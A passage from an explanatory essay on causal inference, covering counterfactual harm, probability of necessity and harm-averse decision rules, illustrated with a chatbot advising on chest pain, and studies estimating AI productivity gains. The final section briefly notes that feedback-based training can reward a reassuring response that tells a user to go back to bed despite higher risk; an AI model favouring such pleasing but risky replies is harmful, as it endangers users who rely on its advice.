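*A First Course in Causal Inference*, a later textbook (2023), agrees with Dawid that the joint distribution of Y(a) and Y(b) is metaphysical but does not agree that the separate distributions are. A table that lists both outcomes for every user implies a complication rate under *a*, which a trial could refute. Richardson and Robins use a potential-outcome model that makes no "cross-world" assumptions, meaning assumptions about Y(a) and Y(b) taken together.

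*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) replies that only an analysis of counterfactuals can show which ones data could settle and what further assumptions the others need. In linear systems, data can settle all of them. For example, if every user sees a doctor exactly 90 minutes later under *a* than under *b*, then a user who saw one after 120 minutes under *a* would have seen one after 30 under *b*. But the constant delay has to be justified, and there is no equivalent assumption for a yes-or-no outcome such as a complication. In the chest case, Dawid's objection therefore still applies to the joint distribution, which attribution needs.

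### A probability for each response

Two of Dawid's critics, Greenland and Robins, had already shown in the late 1980s how to keep potential outcomes without fixing them in advance. They gave each person a probability of the outcome under each treatment. VanderWeele and Robins developed this idea, called stochastic potential outcomes, further in 2012. If r(a) and r(b) are the user's risks of a complication under *a* and *b*, the individual effect is r(a) − r(b).

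The effect on a single user can now be 0.2, which was impossible with settled outcomes. If every user has a 30% risk under *a* and a 10% risk under *b*, then *a* harms all of them equally, including those who come through the week well, by raising their risk by 20 percentage points.

Treating outcomes as stochastic does not solve the fundamental problem, and in one respect makes it worse. If outcomes are settled, an observer learns Y(a) for a user who receives *a*, but if they are stochastic, the observer sees only whether she had a complication, which does not reveal her risk under either response, r(a) or r(b). A trial gives the average risks, but individual risks could be the same for everyone or vary widely.

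Suppose we somehow knew that her risk of the complication was 30% under *a* and 10% under *b*. We could say that *a* tripled her risk, but not whether it caused her complication, because the two risks don't determine how her outcome under *a* is related to her outcome under *b*. One could argue that she would have had 10 of the 30 percentage points of risk under *b* too, which gives a probability of necessity of 20/30, or 67%. Or one could argue that *b* would have given her a 90% chance of avoiding the complication whatever happened under *a*, which gives a probability of necessity of 90%.

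### Beckers' nondeterministic causal models

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) defends the second answer for models that include every cause of the outcome and contain only variables that correspond to something real. Before the response, such a model gives a 30% risk of a complication under *a* and a 10% risk under *b*. The user then receives *a* and has a complication. The probability of a complication under *a* becomes 1 because we have observed that outcome, but the risk under *b* stays at 10% because we have learned nothing about *b*. The probability of necessity is therefore 1 − 0.1, or 90%.

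The two potential outcomes are independent here because the model already includes every cause they could share. If a weak heart raised the risk under both responses, a complication after *a* would be evidence of a weak heart, and so of a higher risk under *b*. Once the model includes the state of her heart, the complication gives no further information about the risk under *b*. Galhotra and Halpern reached an equivalent assumption separately, and Beckers notes that Dawid himself has suggested the idea several times.

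Pearl would instead add a hidden variable that determines what each user would do under each response, as "type of user" did in the four-way table. Beckers asks what this variable stands for. If it is only a label, the analyst has mistaken a bookkeeping device for a feature of the user. If it is meant to describe real characteristics of the user, those characteristics may not exist, and Beckers argues that they can be missing even in a deterministic world.

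Suppose that the complete state of a system is a number from 1 to 6, and that an effect equals that number. A model that records only whether the number is 6 can give only probabilities for the effect when it isn't. A second variable could specify which of the other five numbers it is. But Beckers requires every combination of the variables' values to be possible, so the second variable would have to vary even when the number is 6, and its values would then describe no difference in the world.

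Beckers answers the obvious reply, that we should record the number itself, by arguing that nobody has a good general rule for choosing variables and that everyday concepts often have no agreed translation into physical detail. "Chest discomfort" is probably one such concept. This weakens the case for assuming that a hidden type always exists, but it does not show that our user lacked one.

The 90% also depends on where chance enters. Suppose a blood clot forms by pure chance in 30% of users that night, whichever response they read. Without treatment a clot always leads to a complication, and an ambulance prevents it two times out of three. The complication rates in the trial would again be 30% and 10%. But a user who had a complication after *a* must have had a clot, and *b* would not have prevented the clot, so her chance of avoiding the complication under *b* is 67%. Beckers' method gives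 this answer too, because it holds fixed whatever happened for reasons that the response did not affect.

The same trial therefore fits several accounts of what was left to chance. The third row of the table divides the 1,000 users into the same two groups as before, 200 with alarming symptoms and 800 without, and assumes that users within each group do not differ in any other way.

| What decides who has a complication | Probability of necessity |
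|---|---|
| Pure chance, with risks of 30% and 10% for every user | 90% |
| A chance clot that the response does not affect | 67% |
| Chance, with risks of 70% and 30% in one group and 20% and 5% in the other | 83% |
| Settled types, with monotonicity | 67% |

In the third row, the probability is 70% for a user with alarming symptoms and 95% for one without. The 83% is an average over everyone who had a complication after *a*.

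Beckers acknowledges that the method is useful in practice only where someone can establish that no causes are missing, as with computer programs and manufacturing processes. That may be possible for the sampler that draws a chatbot's words, but it isn't for a user's heart. Hearts differ in ways that affect the risk under both responses, so the first row is almost certainly wrong for chest pain. Watson and Beckers prove that when some causes are hidden, the range goes back to 67–100%.

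### "Would have" and "might not have"

Philosophers have argued about the same point as a question of grammar and truth. They ask whether one of these two sentences about our user must be true: "Under *b*, she would have had a complication" and "Under *b*, she would not have had a complication."

David Lewis, in *Counterfactuals* (1973), thought not. On his account, slightly simplified, the first sentence is true only if she has a complication in all the possible worlds most like ours in which she received *b*. If she has one in only some of them, both sentences are false. Robert Stalnaker held that we evaluate such sentences as if there were a single closest world. When nothing determines which world that is, neither sentence is true or false, but "either she would have or she wouldn't have" is still true, because it holds whichever world we pick.

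Potential-outcomes notation gives Y(b) a value of 0 or 1, which fits Stalnaker's view. If the world is chancy, his view also suggests a modest reading of the notation, on which each way of filling in the missing column is acceptable and none is the correct one. A more radical option comes from J. L. Mackie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, he regarded counterfactuals as condensed arguments that have no truth value. On that view, "*b* would have saved her" is short for an argument that it would have, and we can ask only whether that argument is good.

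Alan Hájek argues for the sceptical view in *Most Counterfactuals Are False*, a manuscript that has circulated for years. If *b* would have left the user with a 10% chance of a complication, then she might have had one, so it is false that she would not have. The same reasoning applies however small the chance is. A ticket in a million-ticket lottery might have won, so it is false that it would have lost. Since physics seems to leave almost any event a tiny chance of going otherwise, Hájek concludes that nearly everything people say about what would have happened is false, including that a glass would have fallen if dropped.

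Many philosophers take that conclusion as a reason to reject one of the premises. Some say that "might" often expresses only the speaker's ignorance, and so doesn't contradict "would". Lewis suggested that a freakishly improbable event makes a world less like ours, so we can ignore worlds where one happens. That may support the claim about the falling glass, but it doesn't support the claim that our user would have been fine, because a one-in-ten complication isn't freakish. If the 10% really was chance, even someone who rejects Hájek's general conclusion should hesitate to say flatly that she would have been fine. Hájek's argument doesn't challenge the weaker claim that she would probably have been fine.

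### What one can say about the user

The views permit different statements about a user who received *a* and had a complication.

| View | What one can say |
|---|---|
| Her outcome under *b* was fixed | Either *b* would have spared her or it would not. The trial makes it 67–100% likely that it would. |
| Only chance, with every cause known | *b* would have given her a stated chance of avoiding the complication, 90% if all users have the same risks. It is wrong to add that she would or would not have avoided it. |
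| Only chance, with some causes hidden | *b* would probably have spared her. The range is still 67–100%. |
| Dawid's | The risk was 30% under *a* and 10% under *b* for users like her. A single figure for causation reflects an assumption as well as the data. |

All four allow a reviewer to say that *a* was the riskier response. They differ over whether someone who says "the chatbot caused this" is guessing at a hidden fact. If there was only a chance of each outcome under *b*, a better scan or a better expert could improve the estimate of her risk, but no evidence could establish what would have happened.

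If there is no fact about what would have happened, that also affects what one should wish had happened. Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, compares two meanings of what someone objectively ought to do. It can mean what an all-knowing, rational being with suitable interests would want her to do, or what there is most reason to do. Hare argues that the two can differ.

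The chest case can show how, if we suppose that the outcomes are pure chance. The system gives *b*, but the user is unlucky and has a complication. An all-knowing being knows that *b* ends in a complication. There is no fact about what *a* would have led to, but the being knows that *a* offered a 70% chance of a good week, so it would want the system to give *a*. Yet there was most reason to give *b*, which carried a third of the risk of *a*. The user's family can reasonably wish that she had received *a* that night, but the developer still has no reason to give *a* to the next user.

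## Whether decisions should count individual harm or average outcomes

A developer who wants as few complications as possible gives *b*, because its complication rate is 10% rather than 30%, whatever the joint distribution. But *b* may cause complications for some users who would have had none under *a*. Researchers disagree about whether a decision should give those users extra weight or count only the average.

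### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues use the two treatments described earlier to argue for giving harm extra weight. The disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 60 + 20 = 80 | 80 |
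| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Richens and colleagues assert that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, even though the survival rates are equal, because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

The figure of 10 harmed patients comes from the description of how treatment 2 works, and assumes that it kills people regardless of whether they would have recovered on their own. The survival rates alone (50% untreated, 80% treated) are consistent with either treatment harming from 0 to 20 patients in 100.

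The paper's definition of harm follows what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Putting a number on this requires a utility U, which measures how good an outcome is for the person, and a default action to compare with. For a person whose outcome we know,

harm = the mean of max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome))

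where the mean covers the outcomes she might have had under the default, given what happened to her. Taking the maximum with 0 means that harm is zero whenever the default would have been no better. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Averaging over patients then gives

expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the right-hand side is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. Someone who maximizes expected utility therefore accepts one more unit of harm in return for one more unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues propose maximizing a harm-penalized utility instead:

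V = U − λ × harm

λ measures how averse the decision-maker is to harm. The mean of V is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is above zero. But survival rates are not enough to calculate V, which requires a causal model that gives each patient's outcomes under the action and the default jointly.

Counting individual harm also requires a default to compare against. For a drug, a natural choice is a placebo, and for a doctor accused of negligence, it is standard practice. For a chatbot, the default might be no reply, the current version's response or the advice a nurse line would give. The choice affects the result, since *a* harms between 20% and 30% of users if *b* is the default but, by definition, harms nobody if *a* is itself the default.

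Another of the paper's examples shows how harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade, because the trade doesn't reduce the variance, and it may cancel the investment instead. A harm-averse assistant ignores losses that Alice would have had anyway. If its aversion is strong enough, it makes the trade, which leaves her $10 better off whatever the market does.

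The paper also applies the penalty to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model fitted to trial data. A λ of 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. According to the model, a somewhat lower dose can remove 90% of the harm while giving up only 2% of the average improvement. That would be an attractive trade, but the 90% figure depends on the model's predictions of how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trials did not observe.

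### Mueller and Pearl's case for counting harm

Mueller and Pearl argue that patients have reason to care about individual effects. Suppose the drug in the trial described earlier, where 10% of patients die with or without it, also relieves pain. If it changes nobody's survival, everyone can safely take it for the pain. If it saves 10% and kills another 10%, Mueller and Pearl expect the drug to scare off patients who can tolerate the pain and to offer hope to those who can't.

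These reactions may not make sense. In both versions of the story, a patient who has no idea whether the drug would save her or kill her has a 90% chance of surviving with or without it. If she cares only about survival and pain, she should take it in both. The versions differ for her only if she has some clue about which group she is in, or would rather die of the disease than of a drug she chose to take.

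A better argument for counting individual harm is that doctors might be able to identify who will be harmed. In Mueller and Pearl's main example, the drug raises survival among men from 21% to 49%, but it also kills the 21% who would have lived without it. A doctor who knows this has a reason to look for a marker, perhaps a gene, that identifies those men. If doctors found one and withheld the drug from them, 70% of all men would survive, which even someone who cares only about the survival rate should want.

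Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that nobody needs the joint distribution to discover this harm. (Stensrud is also a co-author of the tuberculosis example.) Mueller and Pearl had written that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies". The rejoinder points out that their data already contain a marker, namely the treatment a man would choose for himself. Subtracting the survey from the trial gives these survival rates:

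| Men who would | Share of men | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| avoid the drug | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The drug's conditional average effect is +70 points in one group and −70 in the other. A doctor who asks each man what he would choose and follows his answer achieves the 70% survival rate without a new gene test.

Sarvet and Stensrud also prove a general result for cases where researchers have both a trial and comparable records of ordinary use. The data show that a treatment harms some individuals if and only if they show that it is harmful on average among the people who would choose it or among those who would avoid it.

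This answers the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect harm, but it does not help someone who wants to know how much harm there might be. In the chatbot's log, *b* has the lower complication rate both among users the system would give *a* and among those it would give *b*, so neither method detects any harm from *b*. Response *b* could still harm up to 10% of users, which a harm-averse developer would want to consider.

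### What harm aversion costs

Dawid and Senn consider a case in which a penalty on harm changes a decision. Suppose a doctor does not know which treatment a man would choose, and gives a drug only if it would save more than three times as many men as it would kill. The drug would save 49% of men and kill 21%, so the doctor withholds it. Then 21% of men survive instead of 49%, a difference of 280 deaths per 1,000 men. Dawid and Senn "find it hard to construe this as ethical".

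Their argument does not depend on these numbers. If doctors treat exactly those patients for whom the average effect is positive, given what the doctors know, they get as many recoveries as anyone could with the same knowledge. Any rule that changes a decision therefore leads to fewer recoveries, unless the average effect is zero.

A defender can reply that Dawid and Senn assume only the number of recoveries matters. If killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, it may be right to accept fewer survivors. But the doctor would have to explain this to a man who doesn't know which group he is in, and who would more than double his chance of survival by taking the drug. Unless he is unusually averse to dying from a drug, he would choose to take it, and the extra penalty for killing would deny him that choice. I would need a stronger reason than the difference between killing and failing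 to save to withhold the drug.

Dawid and Senn also doubt that a trial and records of ordinary use would cover similar enough patients to be combined. In TARGET, a study of osteoarthritis drugs, some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts still differed at the start, and even those who took lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two parts. Such differences matter less to a doctor who decides by the average effect, because she needs to know only its sign.

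### Why doctors might prefer treatment 1

The objection about lost recoveries does not apply to treatments 1 and 2, because choosing treatment 1 leads to no additional deaths. If doctors are right to prefer treatment 1, something besides the survival rate matters, but it may not be a comparison between each patient's two potential outcomes.

If treatment 1 fails to cure a patient, the patient still lives for a while, so the doctor can try something else. Doctors can also often tell whether a patient died of the drug or of the disease, and they may regard a death from the drug as worse, for reasons of trust or responsibility. Both explanations depend only on what happens under the treatment given.

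A hypothetical treatment 3 can help separate these explanations from counterfactual harm. It kills 20% of patients, all of whom would have died anyway, cures another 30% who would have died without it, and has no effect on the rest. Like treatment 1, it has a survival rate of 80%, saves 30 patients in 100 and harms none by the counterfactual definition. Many doctors would probably still prefer treatment 1. If so, counterfactual harm does not fully explain their preference.

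The possibility of finding markers is even a reason to prefer treatment 2. If doctors could identify the 20% of patients whom treatment 2 would kill and leave them untreated, half of them would recover, and overall survival would rise to 90%. A marker for the patients whom treatment 1 fails to cure would save nobody unless doctors had another treatment for them.

Richens and colleagues accept that penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily can produce the right choice in the original setting. But they prove that, for any objective based only on the circumstances, the action and the observed outcome, the causes of the outcome can change so that the objective favours an action even though another would do at least as well on average with less harm. Retraining the system in the new setting does not prevent this. For example, the disease might change so that treatment 1 becomes the one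 that kills, while both survival rates stay at 80%. The extra penalty would then push doctors towards the more harmful treatment.

The proof uses the paper's own definition of harm, so it should not persuade anyone who rejects that definition. The harm-penalized objective also has a problem in this example, because the treatments can swap roles without changing the survival rates. Someone then has to discover the swap another way and update the causal model. A doctor who records causes of death would notice the change too.

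### Three tuberculosis treatments in a circle

With more than two options, counting harmed individuals can produce rankings that contradict each other. Sawant and Stensrud add a third option, weak antibiotics, to their tuberculosis example. They score the outcomes from 1 to 6: death, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent infection, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects.

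| Option | Scores of six typical patients | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 | 3.5 |

Suppose a hospital adopts a new treatment whenever it would leave at least as many patients better off as worse off. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics are better for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so the hospital adopts them. Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so it switches again. But no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients, so the hospital returns to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from puzzles about dice in which each die tends to beat the next, and the rows of the table can be read as the faces of three dice. Ranking treatments by expected utility cannot produce such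 a cycle, because it gives each treatment a single number, and in this example the three numbers are equal.

A defender of counterfactual harm can answer that the hospital's rule counts people and ignores how much each one gains or loses. The rule treats saving a patient from death with strong antibiotics as equal to sparing a patient nausea with weak ones. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge this. The definition by Richens and colleagues does account for the size of a loss. With their penalty, the hospital switches only if the expected benefit is greater than 1 + λ times the expected harm. Every switch then raises expected utility, so no series of switches can lead back to the start.

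The drawback is that a hospital's choice of treatment can depend on its starting point. All three options have the same expected utility, so a hospital with any aversion to harm never switches. One that began with strong antibiotics keeps giving them, and one that began with no treatment continues to give none, even if both have the same evidence and values. Imposing the same default on every hospital would remove the difference, but someone would have to justify that default.

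Expected utility also depends on a choice, because someone has to decide how much better one outcome is than another. If the six outcomes score 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first with a mean of 6, followed by weak antibiotics with 5 and no treatment with about 4.2. Scores of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverse the order. The circular ranking is therefore a good reason not to rank treatments by the number of people harmed, but a weaker objection to measuring the size of the harm relative to a stated default.

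### Losses that data can evaluate

Koch and Imai (2026) study a broader class of objectives in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. A loss is a negative utility, and a counterfactual loss may depend on a person's outcomes under all options, including those nobody chose. Citing a companion paper, they report that preferences based on a counterfactual loss are transitive, meaning free of circles, if the decision-maker evaluates all potential outcomes together instead of comparing options in pairs.

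The remaining difficulty is to calculate the average loss without the joint distribution. Koch and Imai prove that data can rank every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive. This means that it has the form

loss = a term that does not depend on the decision + a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and one potential outcome

The first term may depend on all the potential outcomes jointly, but it is the same for every decision, so it cancels when we compare two decisions. The average of each remaining term depends only on the distribution of one potential outcome, and a randomized trial provides that distribution.

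Regret, for example, is the gap between the best outcome a person could have had and the outcome she gets. The best outcome is the same whatever the doctor chooses, so ranking treatments by average regret gives the same order as ranking them by average outcome.

The harm penalty is not additive because it depends on both outcomes together. A patient counts as harmed only if she would have survived under the default but dies under the treatment. Any loss that treats killing a patient as worse than failing to save one is also not additive. With a yes-or-no outcome, such a loss becomes additive if we assume monotonicity, but that assumption rules out the harm the penalty was meant to prevent.

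With two options, an additive loss always ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss based only on the actual outcome. With three or more, it can rank them in ways that no ordinary loss can. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release an arrestee, release him under supervision or detain him, and may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision.

Suppose the chatbot could also give a third response, *c*, which advises seeing a doctor the next morning, and that complications follow *c* in 15% of users. The developer assigns a loss of 1 to each complication, and a loss of 0.1 whenever the chatbot recommends an ambulance to a user for whom *c* would have been enough. The average losses are 0.30 for *a*, 0.15 for *c*, and 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.185 for *b*, so *c* is best. The added loss for *b* should be smaller in a population where *c* works less well,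 so a fixed penalty for every ambulance recommendation would not express the same concern. The developer can calculate all these averages from the separate complication rates for each response, even though the loss includes a burden on individuals who did not need an ambulance.

### A treatment rule with a weight on harm

Someone who wants to use the harm penalty itself has to work with bounds, and Watson and Beckers show that bounds can be enough for a decision. If the default is no treatment, the rule is to treat when

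benefit > (1 + λ) × harm

where benefit and harm are the shares of patients helped and harmed. Benefit equals harm plus the average effect, so this is the same as treating when harm is less than the average effect divided by λ. Watson and Beckers set λ to 2, which matches the factor of three in Dawid and Senn's example. With an average effect of 28 points, the doctor treats if harm is below 14%. The ranges below are the ones given earlier for their version of the drug example.

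| Data and assumption | Patients harmed | Decision if λ = 2 | λ up to which treatment is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0–21% | Undecided | 1.33 |
| Trial and records | 0–16% | Undecided | 1.75 |
| With stochastic monotonicity | 0–11.5% | Treat | 2.44 |
| With ordinary monotonicity | 0% | Treat | No limit |

The doctor only needs to know that the share harmed is below 14%, not the exact figure. This partly answers Dawid and Senn's complaint that the share usually remains unknown. In one of their examples, the share harmed lies between 0 and 12%, so the rule justifies treatment without any assumption about monotonicity. Watson and Beckers explicitly set aside the ethical objection.

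In the chest case, with *a* as the default, *b* has an average benefit of 20 points, so a developer with a λ of 2 gives *b* if it harms fewer than 10% of users. The trial alone can't settle the decision, because its results are consistent with harm to up to and including 10% of users. Stochastic monotonicity lowers this upper bound to 8.75%, so the developer can give *b*. With a λ of 3, harm must be below 6.7%, and the 8.75% bound is too high to settle the decision. If the developer then keeps *a* out of caution, 200 more users in every 1,000 have a complication than with *b*.

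Chance makes the weight harder to interpret. Suppose each patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without a pill. If the two outcomes are independent, as in the models that Watson and Beckers use, 25% of patients would recover without the pill but not with it, so the pill counts as harming them. Watson and Beckers acknowledge this and suggest using the amount of harm counted for an ineffective treatment as a guide when choosing λ. That may help with calibration, but it is odd to penalize a doctor for harm attributed to a pill that doesn't change anyone's chances.

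### Choosing between a calm and a blunt response

Suppose a developer wants to replace *a* and has written two candidates. The calm response lists warning signs and asks the user to call an ambulance if she has any. The blunt response tells her that she could be dying and must get to hospital at once. More users act on the blunt response, but some panic and crash their cars on the way.

| Per 1,000 users | *a* | Calm | Blunt |
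|---|---|---|---|
| Complications | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Avoid a complication they would have had under *a* | 0 | 100 | 180 |
| Have a complication they would have avoided under *a* | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Benefit minus three times harm | 0 | 100 | −60 |

The calm and blunt responses have equally good average outcomes, and both do better than *a*. The harm-averse developer, with *a* as the default and a λ of 2, ranks the calm response first, *a* second and the blunt response last. If the blunt response were the only alternative, this developer would keep *a* and accept 100 more complications per 1,000 users.

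A trial would show the developer only the first row. Those rates are consistent with each new response harming anywhere from 0 to 20% of users, and the rule requires less than 5%, so the developer could not tell whether either response meets it. But the developer could record what kind of complication each user had. If the blunt group had 80 car crashes and the calm group had none, that would be a good reason to choose the calm response, or to add "don't drive yourself" to the blunt one. If the added words prevented all the crashes and changed nothing else, the blunt response's complication rate would fall to 12%, and the blunt response would be the better choice on both criteria.

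## How users, reviewers and models estimate the missing outcome

A user who says that a chatbot saved her an hour has estimated how long she would have taken without it, which is the missing outcome. Reviewers, language models and statistical software make similar estimates from different information. Nobody can compare an estimate for one user with her true Y(b), so researchers usually check these methods against an average over many cases or an observed outcome.

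### What developers believed about their own speed

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether people can judge how AI affects their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

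| Estimate | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

The developers were slower with AI but still believed afterwards that it had made them faster. They had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, since their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which they never saw on any task because they did each task only once.

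Screen recordings suggest one reason for the mistake. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have thought it also took less time.

The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and correcting for this gives 19%. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may help more. The trial refutes the developers' belief about their average. A developer who says that AI saved him an hour on one bug could still be right, and the trial cannot test his claim.

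### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now appeared to shorten tasks by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer).

METR does not trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said that they had kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Random assignment makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it can't do anything about the tasks that people never submit, and these are probably the ones on which AI helps most.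 METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates and calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. (It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off.)

Giving everyone the same task avoids this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, but because the pilot compared two models, it doesn't show how much either one helped relative to working alone.

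Surveys are cheaper than trials, but their answers depend heavily on what respondents assume the alternative is. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

Suppose a researcher spends an hour with AI on a dashboard that would have taken her ten hours by hand. She is ten times as fast on that task, but without AI she would have skipped the dashboard and spent the hour on something else. METR (2026) therefore separates three quantities: the speed-up on the tasks people would have done without AI, the speed-up on the tasks they choose once they have it, and the change in the value of their work. A worker who reports a tenfold gain may be giving the second quantity when a manager wants the third.

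Seven survey respondents gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial or because they do different kinds of work.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls in October 2026 that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which had spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data, called the polls very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible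 range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check this estimate properly.

### Claude's estimates for single conversations

A language model can produce an estimate for every conversation without asking the user anything. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), researchers sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude read each transcript. One prompt asked how many hours a competent professional with the right knowledge and tools would need for the same work. Another asked how many minutes the user had spent, including time to read and think. Then

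time saved = 1 − (time with AI / time without AI)

By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude cut the time for individual tasks by about 80%. Planning a school curriculum, for example, took an estimated 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours. Both times in the formula are estimates, including the time with AI, which someone could in principle have measured.

Anthropic first checked whether Claude's estimates were consistent across differently worded prompts. On 1,800 conversations, the estimates had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. This consistency rules out some noise, but estimates from different prompts can still share the same error.

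The second check used 1,000 programming tasks from Jira, a tool for tracking work, with records of how long each had really taken.

| Estimator | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

A rank correlation is 1 if the estimator puts all the tasks in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, Claude's correlation of 0.44 means that it would pick the longer of two random tasks about 65% of the time, compared with about 67% for the developers. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude's result is respectable because it came close to the developers, who knew the code, after seeing only each task's title and description.

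However, neither kind of correlation can show that an estimator doubles the length of every task, because doubling preserves the order of the tasks and the spacing between the logarithms of their times. That error does change the calculated time saved. If Claude estimates 90 minutes for a task that the user finished in 18, the calculated saving is 80%, but if the task would really have taken 45 minutes without Claude, the true saving is 60%. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate times, especially for short tasks, and underestimated long ones.

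The estimate also describes someone other than the user. If a tenant has Claude draft a letter to her landlord, a lawyer might have needed an hour to write it, while she might have needed three or sent no letter. Using the lawyer's hour as her missing outcome assumes that the two people are interchangeable, which is a version of Holland's unit homogeneity. Claude also cannot see what she does after the chat ends, such as correcting a wrong date. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that randomized trials have typically found smaller time savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss of time.

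METR (2026) later applied the same formula to 5,305 transcripts that seven of its staff had produced in one month with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This time the researcher estimated the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the staff member had typed at least one message. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. The resulting speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

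On 34 transcripts that staff had also estimated, the model's answers were on average within a factor of two to three of theirs, and usually higher. An error of that size can change whether a single case counts as time saved or lost. If the model estimates three hours but the work would have taken anywhere from one to nine hours without AI, a person who spent an hour and a half with the agent may have lost half an hour or saved seven and a half. The staff were also guessing, because nobody had done the work without AI, so the comparison tests whether the two sets of estimates agree, not whether they are accurate.

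When METR asked several staff at the end of the day how much faster they had worked, their estimates were all lower than the method's result. The researcher treats that result as a soft upper limit on the true gain, partly because people use the agent for work they would otherwise skip. In an internal survey, Anthropic staff estimated that such work made up 27% of what they did with Claude's help.

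### Simulating the user's week

Chatbot developers also need estimates of what follows a response, because they train their models on people's ratings. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters say which of two responses they prefer, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. A rater who answers right after the conversation has to guess what each response will lead to, and the response itself can influence the guess. Our user might well rate *a* highly at midnight because it told her she could go back to bed.

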